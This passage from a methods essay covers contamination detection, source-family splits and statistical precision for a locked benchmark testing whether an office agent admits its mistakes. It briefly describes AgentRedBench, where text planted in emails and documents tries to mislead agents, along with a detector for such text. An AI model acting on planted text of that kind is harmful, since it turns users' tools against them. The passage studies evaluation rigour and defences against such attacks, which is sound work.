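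A low n-gram overlap rate is therefore weak evidence that two sets are independent. Wang and colleagues found that their training data contained 1.45% of the 7-grams in ToolEmu, a safety test for agents, and none of its 13-grams. They concluded that there was no contamination, but they had built part of that data with tools from ToolEmu. Scenarios that use the same tools are likely to involve similar situations, and n-gram matching cannot detect a similar situation described in different words.

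*AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, has a related problem. Its developers searched the web for each of their 135 multiple-choice questions and found that at most 12 overlapped noticeably with a page, but they had already reworded the questions to avoid such matches. A more informative check used their 150 practical challenges. Models tended to do worse on the 85 that had official solutions online than on the other 65.

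### Jaccard similarity and where to put the threshold

Jaccard similarity ignores word order, or most of it. It treats each text as a set, either of words or of n-grams, and divides what the two sets share by what they contain together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The locked scenario has 20 distinct words. The light edit replaces two of them, so the two texts share 18 words and contain 22 between them, and J = 18/22 = 0.82. The control replaces one word, so J = 19/21 = 0.90. The rewrite has 24 distinct words and shares only "the", "a" and "for" with the original, so J = 3/41 = 0.07.

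Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, used a similarity threshold of 0.85 when they assembled two tests of tool use. They removed any candidate whose prompt or tool call reached that threshold when compared with their training data or another of their tests, and took the next candidate from a list fixed in advance. They did this before running any model, so scores could not influence which items stayed.

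In the office-agent example, a threshold of 0.85 flags the control but misses both duplicates. A threshold of 0.80 also flags the light edit. To catch the rewrite, the company would have to lower the threshold to 0.07, where almost any two English texts of this length would match. Real scenarios are longer, so small edits change the score less. In a scenario with 200 different words, a developer would have to replace 17 of them to bring the score below 0.85. Longer scenarios can cause false alarms, though, if they all open with the same 600-word description of the tools, because every pair then looks alike. The company should remove the shared template before comparing texts.

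For 240,000 pairs, a computer can calculate J directly. For a web-scale corpus it can't, and engineers use an estimate called MinHash.

1. The program applies a hash function to every element of a set and keeps only the smallest value.
2. It repeats this with, say, 128 different hash functions, so that 128 numbers now stand for the whole text.
3. It compares two texts by counting how many of their 128 numbers agree. The share that agree is the estimate of J.

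This works because each hash function in effect puts the elements in random order. Every element of the combined set A ∪ B has the same chance of coming first, and the two minima are equal exactly when the first element belongs to both sets, which has probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. With 128 functions and a true similarity of 0.85, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 128), or about 0.03, so the estimate for a pair close to the threshold can fall on either side of it.

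### Comparing the meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This can connect "paid the invoice twice" with "double the money owed", but it also puts the control very close to the original, since both are about invoices, logs and summaries.

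Yang and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For each of three subjects, they mixed 100 pairs of original and reworded questions with 100 random pairs and measured each method by its F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every duplicate and flags nothing else. The 10-gram check scored 0 on reworded questions in all three subjects. An embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English rewordings but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. No single similarity threshold suited every subject. At 0.8, the embedding model could tell reworded algebra questions from unrelated ones but missed reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it flagged many unrelated algebra questions because algebra questions all resemble one another. A set of 1,200 scenarios about office agents and their mistakes would probably have the same problem as algebra, since its scenarios are also likely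 to be similar.

Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist the nearest training items for each test item, and had GPT-4 judge each pair. This method scored at least 0.94 on every version of the three subjects. However, the test was fairly easy, because random pairs of questions are simpler to reject than near misses like the control.

A team also has to tell the judge what counts as a duplicate. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. That definition suits programming problems but is too broad for a disclosure test, since the company hopes that an agent which learns to admit one mistake will admit them all. Its judge would do better to check whether both scenarios involve the same mistake and the same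 fact to report. By that standard, the rewrite that every word-based check missed is a duplicate, and the control is not.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, a Gemini model, against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It identified at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. It did worse when one problem only contained the other, missing 16.5% of such pairs in one benchmark and 30.4% in another.

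Because duplicates are rare, even a 5.5% error rate can make most of a judge's flags wrong. Suppose the company has its judge compare each of the 400 locked scenarios with the 20 nearest development scenarios, and that 40 of these 8,000 pairs are true duplicates. The judge finds about 38 of them, but it may also flag up to 438 pairs that are not duplicates. At that upper limit, only about one flag in twelve would be right. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a stronger model over the flagged pairs for this reason. The company's set is small enough that people could read the flagged pairs instead before deciding whether to quarantine anything.

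### What ordinary filters missed in a real training set

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and 1% of the earlier web data, about 260 gigabytes. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They then ran the confirmed duplicates through the filters that AI companies have described.

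| Filter | Share removed, Codeforces | Share removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (0.8 or above) with 13-grams | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures may somewhat understate how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already cleaned the data, so some of the easy duplicates were probably gone. What counts as a duplicate also depends on a broad definition and a fallible judge. Still, even a filter ten times as effective would have left many duplicates in place. The filters also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one Olmo dataset. The team has since corrected this.

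### How much a leak raises the score

The largest effects come from deliberate training on reworded tests. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until an n-gram check no longer detected them, then trained Meta's Llama 2 models on the result. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, a related model's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, while GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions still produced a score of 80.9% on the English originals. These are worst-case results, since the models in the MMLU experiment trained on the reworded questions 16 times, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

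In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how test scores change with the number of copies of the test in the training text. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed in between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. Scores stayed near those of models trained without any copies up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

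By a rough calculation, the hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. But the leak affected the models at far fewer copies than it took to raise their scores. After training on a single copy, almost all of them assigned the correct solutions a higher probability than the fitted curves predict for any amount of clean training.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero at every dose they tested, which showed that the models had only memorized the solutions. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, as did making the model's choice of each next word more random. At 1,000 copies, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40. They caution against extrapolating to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and can solve many of the problems without memorizing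 them.

Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates (new versions) of the problems in one half only. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. They then repeated the experiment with a number of duplicates they considered realistic, four of each chosen problem among 10,000 training examples. On the half that was not duplicated, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained without any duplicates.

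This dose came from MBPP, whose simple exercises have unusually many duplicates, and part of Olmo's gain came from the clean version getting worse with further training. The effect also did not appear everywhere. Rewordings of the ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by almost nine points.

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. A model of 344 million parameters can barely do competition mathematics, so it can only gain by memorising. A larger model can probably pick up the style of a benchmark and the kind of reasoning it rewards. The MuSR result is more worrying for a locked set, because if a few leaked scenarios can raise the score on all the others, the company can't repair the score by deleting the leaked ones. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, also criticise deletion, but because it changes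 the test and becomes unreliable once contamination is moderate or severe.

### The reworded GPQA questions

In 2026 the developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, discovered that they had accidentally included reworded test questions in a dataset, as Yang and colleagues had done deliberately. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes the dataset as reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has no training portion. Its publishers released all the questions as one file, which the hosting site labels "train" by default. The Soofi pipeline selected data by that label, so it took the test questions, reworded them and added German machine translations.

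The developers did not notice the contamination during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the best-known part of the test, climbed gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Other scores rose by similar amounts or more over the same period, including one by 18.3 points. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak. Outsiders found the test questions soon after release by reading the published dataset. If the developers had kept their data private, as most companies do, the score would probably still be accepted.

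They withdrew the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared, and released a corrected dataset. They also disclosed that the same mistake had let three other benchmarks into the training data, though they had not reported results on any of them. For future models, they check each dataset against a list of what its original publication describes as training data, and screen the final mixture for n-gram overlap with their tests. The list addresses the cause of this leak, but the n-gram screen would probably have missed it, since n-gram matching fails to detect rewording and translation.

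Their account is unusually complete. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a standard disclosure template to make such accounts routine. It also sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard each one defeats.

### Canary strings

Outside evaluators who cannot search a company's training data need evidence from the model itself. The publisher of a test can prepare for this by putting a canary string, a long random code that exists nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then keep the test out of their training data by discarding any document that contains the code. Anyone can later give a model the first half of the code and see whether it completes the rest. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, includes such a string. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, counts BIG-bench among the new tests designed to resist leaks.

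A model that completes the code has almost certainly trained on text containing it, but that text may have been either the test or a web page that quoted the code. A failure to complete it proves even less, because the model may have seen the code too few times to memorise it, or its developers may have removed the code and kept the questions. Copying a single question into a forum, or rewording it as the Soofi pipeline did, also usually leaves out the code. In the office-agent example, the custodian should put the code in the stored files but remove it from what the agent receives. Otherwise, every run will send the code to the model company along with the scenario.

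Evaluators can also ask a model for the test content directly. OpenAI's post *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes models that reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks in this widely used programming benchmark. OpenAI concluded that all the models it examined had seen at least some of the tasks in training, and it stopped reporting the score.

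A model's failure to recite a test does not prove that it never saw the test, because a model can benefit from a test it cannot recite. Statistical methods that look for subtler traces do poorly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several on a model that was deliberately contaminated and then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The methods averaged roughly 50% to 57%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They had done little better before the extra training.

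### Twin tests

A twin test is a new set of questions written to match an old one. A model that memorized the old questions should do worse on the twin. The best-known example is GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

Later researchers have altered existing questions instead of writing new ones, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) applied the idea to a model that answers questions about images. The altered questions were slightly easier for the model before contamination, when it got 56.4% of them right and 52.1% of the originals. After three rounds of training on contaminated data, it got 79.6% of the originals right but only 44.8% of the altered questions.

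Memorisation on that scale is easy to see. A small gap could be chance, and a larger one could come from a difference in difficulty, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on the test, either. In the MuSR experiment, training on one half of the problems raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. Scores on a twin written in the same way would presumably have risen too, so the comparison would not have revealed the training.

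Spiesberger and colleagues therefore suggest adding a related benchmark that was built differently. If the score rises on the target benchmark but not on the related one, the gain is probably specific to the target. This comparison can still mislead. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval, the related benchmark they had chosen, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have become better at programming, or the two benchmarks may be too similar. The same doubt applies to the company's 1,200 scenarios, because the generator can make many from one source.

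## Splitting by source when scenarios are generated

It would have been simpler for the company to generate all 1,200 scenarios, shuffle them and assign 600 to development, 400 to the locked set and 200 to the reserve. No scenario would be in two sets, but each has 19 siblings from the same incident report, and on average nine or ten of them would be in the development set. The chance that a given locked scenario would have no sibling there is less than one in 500,000. The team would in effect have tuned the agent on all 60 incidents, and the locked score would measure how well the agent handles new versions of incidents the team had already studied.

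Text matching would miss much of this overlap, so a record of where each scenario came from is a better guide.

### The same mistake in other sciences

Researchers in many fields now train predictive models on their data, and they often split the data in the way just described. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 reviews from 17 fields that together cast doubt on 294 papers. Every review reported leakage, meaning that the way the data were collected, sampled or prepared gave the model information it would not have in real use. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

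Many of those papers had cruder faults, such as no separate test set. But 11 of the 41 reviews report that training and test data were not independent. One review found this in 42 of 59 molecular biology papers, and another in all 17 papers it examined on satellite images. A study of tissue samples claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but the same patients appeared in both its training and test data.

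Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count also doesn't measure how common the problem is, because a review that found nothing wrong would not be on the list.

They allow related items on both sides of the split only if the claim is about data that are related in the same way. If the company only wanted to know how its agent handles further versions of these 60 incidents, a random split would be correct. But it wants to know about mistakes that nobody has written up yet, so the incidents in the locked set have to be new to the team.

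### Authors and templates as sources

Scenarios can also be related because the same person wrote them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three public question sets in which a few paid writers had produced most of the items. They trained BERT, an early language model, on some writers' questions, tested it on questions by others, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower with five unseen writers than with the random split, for all five groups of writers they tried. On the other two sets, accuracy fell in only about half the trials.

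Such a drop could also occur because some people write harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's questions into the training data. On two of the three sets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the drop there came mainly from the model's lack of exposure to the writer. On the third set, accuracy barely changed. Developers who only edit a prompt give an agent much less to imitate than BERT had, so the effect of a shared author may be smaller for them.

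Templates raise a similar problem. Researchers who test programs that turn English questions into database queries used to check only that no question appeared in two sets. "Which flights leave Boston?" could then be in the training set and "Show me departures from Denver" in the test set, although their queries differ only in the city. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) proposed replacing such names with variables, treating queries that then match as one, and randomly assigning each query, with all its questions, to a single set. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks table and column names, so that queries with the same structure count as one even if they concern different things.

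*EHRSQL* (2023), a test on hospital records, does the opposite by including every template in every set and varying only the paraphrases. Its scores measure how well a system handles new wordings of familiar questions, which may be all a hospital needs. The test sets in *TrustSQL* (2024) mix familiar and unfamiliar query structures so that researchers can compare results on the two.

AppWorld, in which an agent runs everyday errands in nine simulated apps, is closer to the company's test. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) explains that AppWorld's tasks come from templates, such as a request to buy a shirt with blanks for the colour and size. The test sets contain whole templates, with three tasks each. *ExpHarness* (2026) counts 56 templates in the normal set and 139 in the challenge set. The challenge set also requires two apps that appear in no other set. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent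 with Skill Library* (2025) quotes 2024 success rates for GPT-4o of about 49% on the normal set and 30% on the challenge set. The challenge tasks are harder in other ways too, so it isn't clear how much of that gap comes from the unfamiliar apps.

### From records to source families

Scenarios belong to the same source family if they share a source closely enough that seeing one helps with another. The custodian can build the families and assign them as follows.

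1. For every scenario, the generating program records the incident report, the template, the prompt and any examples in it, the model and its version, and the people who wrote or edited the text.
2. The custodian links any two scenarios that share an origin. A search for near-duplicates adds links that the records miss, for instance when two reports describe the same incident.
3. Scenarios joined by a chain of links form one family. If A shares a report with B, and B shares an author with C, all three belong together.
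4. A program assigns whole families by a fixed random rule. It might add a secret number to each family's label, compute a hash of the result and sort the families by hash. The first 30 go to development, the next 20 to the locked set and the last 10 to the reserve.
5. The custodian records the rule, the secret number and the resulting list before anyone runs a model on any scenario.

Without the last step, someone could try 50 secret numbers and keep the split with the best locked score, which would bias the result in the same way as picking the best of 50 prompts. The custodian also has to guard against later changes to the files. In *EMMA* (2026), the researchers generated their split once from fixed versions of the data, and their program stops if a fingerprint of the split no longer matches.

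One employee and one template produced all 1,200 scenarios, so if the company followed step 3 strictly, they would all belong to one family and couldn't be split. The company can either bring in a second employee and template or decide to ignore some links. Ignoring a link amounts to claiming that the shared origin gives no useful help, so the company should state that claim in its report. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the general problem hard because researchers often don't know how their data depend on each other.

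Without opening the locked set, the company can estimate how much the agent's score rises when tuning and test scenarios share an incident. It tunes the agent on 20 of the 30 development sources and tests it on the other 10, then starts again with a random split of the same 600 scenarios. If the score is much higher with the random split, shared incidents are raising it. The estimate will be rough with only ten test sources.

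Splitting by family is easy to confuse with stratifying, which spreads each category evenly over the sets. For one of its tests, *EMMA* takes 4 training and 16 test items from each of 23 categories, so every category appears in both sets. The company can combine the two methods by stratifying by broad type of mistake, so that payments, deletions and missed deadlines occur in every set, while keeping each incident report in only one set.

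### Separate generators

Even when the incident reports are in different sets, the scenarios made from them can resemble one another because the same template, prompt and language model produced them. An agent might learn that the template always puts the error in the third line of the log.

The company should therefore use one generator for the 30 development sources and another for the remaining 30, each with its own template, prompt, example scenarios and, if possible, language model. The locked and reserve sets need to share the second generator, because otherwise a difference between generators could look like a leak.

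A generator must never receive locked scenarios as examples. Generating prompts usually include a few finished scenarios for the model to imitate, and a developer who includes a locked one may fill the development set with near-duplicates of it. Doing so also sends the locked text to whichever company runs the generating model. Similarly, using development scenarios as examples for the locked generator may fill the locked set with near-duplicates of them. It is safer to write a few examples for each generator and use them for nothing else.

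*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the choice of generator matters. It tests whether text written by language models and planted in emails, documents and similar places can mislead an office agent. Dingeto and Leeney also trained a small detector to recognise planted text, using training data in which two Anthropic models had written all of it.

| Who wrote the planted text | Texts tested | Detected | 95% interval |
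|---|---|---|---|
| The two models used in training | 133 | 99.2% | 97.7–100% |
| An OpenAI model not used in training | 269 | 85.5% | 81.4–89.6% |
| A Google model not used in training | 90 | 90.0% | 83.3–95.6% |

The share of missed texts rose from less than 1% to 14.5% and 10%. Dingeto and Leeney call the drop in performance modest, and it may be acceptable for a working detector. But an evaluator who had tested only on text from the two models used in training would have thought the detector almost perfect.

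The rows are not fully comparable because the 133 texts in the first row come from four software products that were absent from the training data, while the other two rows come from a sample of 96 scenarios covering all 24 products, with a different mix of attack types. The new models' text may also be harder to detect no matter how the detector was trained. Geva and colleagues' method could help settle this by adding a few texts by the new models to the training data and measuring how fast detection improves.

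Even so, the choice of what to split by seems to matter. Leaving four software products out of the training data did almost no harm to the detector's performance. When Dingeto and Leeney instead left out one of three attack types, the detector caught only 82–89% of that type. Splitting only by product would have hidden most of the detector's weakness.

They also found a leak between the harmful and the harmless examples. Another version of the detector read the user's request as well as the suspect text, and it made no errors on the held-out data. When they swapped the requests between the two kinds of example, the detector flagged 80% of the harmless texts, because it had learned which collection a request came from. The company could cause the same problem by using one generator for scenarios in which the agent has made a mistake and another for controls in which it has not. Within each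 set, a single generator should write both.

Separate generators make it harder to interpret a gap between the development and locked scores. If the agent scores 80% on the development scenarios and 70% on the locked ones, the team may have overfitted, or the second generator may produce harder scenarios. As in *TrustSQL*, the company could run half the locked sources through the development generator and compare the agent's scores on the two halves. But with ten sources in each half, this comparison would detect only a very large difference.

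### Keeping only what one model failed

Generators often produce many scenarios that are broken or too easy, and developers commonly filter them by running a model and keeping the ones it fails. AgentRedBench started with 1,731 raw scenarios. Dingeto and Leeney kept the 648 whose planted text had at least partly misled Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, during development. They then kept at most five for each combination of product and attack type, which left 258, and a time limit on the final run reduced the set to 215.

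The filter removes faulty scenarios, such as those that refer to tools that don't exist, but it also removes working scenarios that Haiku happened to handle correctly. Dingeto and Leeney therefore describe their absolute rates as upper bounds on what a random sample of scenarios would show, and rely on the ranking of the models instead. They plan to test the 1,516 raw scenarios outside the final set.

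The distortion can be large. Suppose the office agent discloses its mistake 90% of the time in half of the raw scenarios and 50% of the time in the other half, or 70% overall. The company runs it once on 1,000 raw scenarios and keeps only the failures, about 50 from the easier half and 250 from the harder half. If the company runs the same agent again on these 300, the expected disclosure rate is about 57%. The agent failed all 300 the first time, so a careless team could report an improvement from 0% to 57% without changing anything.

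A different agent that also discloses 70% of the time overall, but finds different scenarios difficult, would still score 70% on the same 300. The filter has put 13 points between two equally good agents. In general, let q be the chance that the filtering model fails a given scenario, and p the chance that another model fails it. On the scenarios that survive the filter, the other model's expected failure rate is

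E[pq] / E[q] = E[p] + Cov(p, q) / E[q]

The covariance term is large for a model that fails on the same scenarios as the filtering model, and usually largest for the filtering model itself. The rates in AgentRedBench are upper bounds only if this term is positive, which is likely because models tend to fail on the same scenarios. The ranking of models is less secure than Dingeto and Leeney suggest. On the final set, planted text misled Haiku in 79.5% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company, in 32.1%. They attribute this gap to differences in training, but some of it may exist because Haiku was the filtering model. I would be surprised if that explained all 47 points, but smaller gaps between Haiku and the other models are less reliable.

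Selecting which cases to include can also make a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted autism after leaving out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

The company should use human reviewers or a scripted solution to check whether each raw scenario works, and keep every valid one regardless of how any model performs on it. If it wants a harder set for finding weaknesses, it can filter the development scenarios. It should leave the locked set unfiltered, or at least set aside a random sample of valid raw scenarios to estimate the absolute rate.

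### How many scenarios the locked set is worth

How much information the 400 locked scenarios lose by coming from only 20 incidents depends on r, the correlation between the agent's results on two scenarios from the same source. Suppose each result has variance v and each source has m scenarios. If the results were independent, the variance of their total would be mv. With correlation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rv, and the total becomes

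mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of scenarios n by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 400, m = 20 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample size is about 138. The standard error at 70% rises from 2.3 to 3.9 percentage points.

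A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for related questions, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages each, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. Solving the formula for r gives very rough correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. At 0.3, the company's 400 scenarios would be equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and the standard error would be 5.9 points.

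The company can avoid guessing r by averaging the 20 results from each source and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. For more complicated cases, the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related items. But 20 sources are few for any such method. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the standard corrections tend to understate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that the usual intervals fail on small grouped tests, and considers a Bayesian model that includes the groups explicitly. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which at least warns the reader.

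Correlation also makes the reserve a weaker check for leaks. With r = 0.1, the score on its 200 scenarios from 10 sources has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the difference between the locked and reserve scores has a standard error of 6.8 points. A gap of up to about 13 points could therefore be due to chance, compared with 8 points if all the scenarios were independent.

To make the score more precise, the company can generate more scenarios from each source or find more sources. The table compares the two, again for r = 0.1 and a true rate of 70%.

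| Locked sources | Scenarios per source | Total | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 163 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 3.4 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 | 3.2 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 286 | 2.7 points |

Spreading the same 400 scenarios over 40 sources helps more than generating 2,000 from the original 20. With 20 sources, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however many scenarios the generator produces.

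But new sources cost more than new scenarios, since someone has to find each incident report, remove the names and check what happened. If a source costs C times as much as a scenario, the most precise result for a given budget comes from about √(C × (1 − r)/r) scenarios per source. For C = 50 and r = 0.1 this is 21, so the company's choice of 20 would be sensible. It falls to about 9 for C = 10 and r = 0.1, and to about 11 for C = 50 and r = 0.3.

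Using more sources also limits the damage from a single leak. With 40 sources of 10 scenarios each, one published incident report forces the custodian to quarantine 10 scenarios instead of the 20 in the present design.

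## Prompt iteration, the freeze and the final run

Splitting by source keeps scenarios related to the locked ones out of the development set. The team then spends weeks with its 600 development scenarios, rewriting the agent's prompt after each batch of failures. Like training, each rewrite carries information from the scenarios into the system, even though the model's weights stay the same. The development score rises partly because of this information.

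### Choosing a prompt uses up data

Early prompting researchers were impressed that a language model could learn a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, which they called few-shot learning. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that these researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. It called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that, to be fair, it should be compared with ordinary training on the same total number of examples.

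Perez and colleagues then measured what happens without the extra examples. They tested nine models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on questions about 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each type. When they chose a prompt using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best prompt, which they had identified with held-out examples. For the largest model, this method selected the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

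Some of those 5 to 7 points may be luck. Perez and colleagues seem to have scored the best prompt on the same questions they used to choose it, about 120 for each type of fact. The highest of 12 scores is usually a little higher than the same prompt would get on new questions.

### How an optimiser rewrites a prompt

Software can now do the rewriting. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts as follows.

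1. It divides the available examples into a feedback set and a validation set.
2. It runs the current prompt on a few feedback examples and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.
3. A scoring function returns a number for each answer and a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message or the parts of a rubric that the answer failed.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the transcripts and the explanations, and writes a new version.
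5. If the new version does better on the same few examples, the program scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

A human team does much the same, but more slowly. Either way, details from the examples can end up in the prompt. One prompt that GEPA wrote for a question-answering system recommends queries like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like it came from a training question.

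The optimiser picks the winning candidate by its validation score, so that score can't serve as an unbiased final result. Agrawal and colleagues therefore kept a separate test set for each of their six benchmarks. The table shows the average results on these sets and three cases in which optimisation did harm. MIPROv2 and Trace are rival optimisers, and merging is an optional step that combines parts of two candidates.

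| Model and optimiser | Test set | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | Average of six | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, GEPA | Average of six | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, GEPA with merging | IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 | AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Trace | PUPA (protecting private data) | 78.6 | 74.2 |

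The average gains are large, so most of what GEPA learned was useful on new questions. The loss on AIME-2025 is about two problems out of 30 and could be chance. On IFBench, the returned prompt scored almost nine points lower than the starting prompt on new questions. GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool and returns the candidate with the best validation score, so the returned prompt must have done at least as well as the starting prompt on the validation set. A developer without a test set would therefore have adopted it.

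*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) found a much larger gap when coding agents tried to improve other agents. Across five tasks, the improved agents gained 13.1 points on the development cases but only 1.8 on held-out cases from the same pool. Only 13 of the 25 runs produced an agent that beat the one it started from.

In another group of tasks, the coding agents had to build a new agent from a written requirement and two example cases. In runs with a development score of 90 or more, the delivered agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. That comparison exaggerates overfitting, because Wang and colleagues deliberately wrote held-out cases for parts of the requirement that the two examples didn't cover.

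### Matching the holdout to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that seven had no holdout set and no plan to add one. Without a holdout set, developers can take shortcuts, even unintentionally, that work only on the benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the right holdout depends on how general an agent is supposed to be, and they distinguish four levels. If the agent only has to handle more cases of a familiar kind, held-out cases of that kind are enough. If it should keep working as conditions change, the held-out cases should come from changed conditions. A claim about a whole domain, such as web browsing, requires unseen tasks from that domain, and a claim of general ability requires unseen domains.

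*General Social Agents* (2025) shows how a match on familiar data can mislead. It describes simulated players for a game in which people choose a number from 11 to 20. Each simulated player had a fixed number and always chose it. By adjusting how many players had each number, an optimiser could reproduce the choices in one sample of human data. The mixture failed when the rules changed, because the players kept choosing the same numbers. New data from the original game might not have revealed the problem.

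The company's locked set contains new incidents, but they all take place in an office with a mailbox, a ledger and a payment tool. A score on this set is evidence of whether an agent admits to new mistakes in that office, but only weak evidence of whether the agent would admit to a mistake in a hospital's records.

A separate holdout can also become a development set unintentionally. In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) tested an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity network. Shamseldein used 50 scenarios for reporting and 56 others for improving the prompt, and no user message appeared word for word in both sets. In 15 of the 50, the agent should have asked for necessary information missing from the request, but it did so in only two. Shamseldein then added a stricter rule for such requests and reran the same 15 scenarios, and the agent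 passed them all.

The final result was 42 out of 50, or 84%. If the agent had still failed those 13 scenarios, the score would have been 58%. The stricter rule may be a real improvement, but a score on the scenarios that exposed the fault can't show how well the rule works on others.

### Twenty-seven private variants

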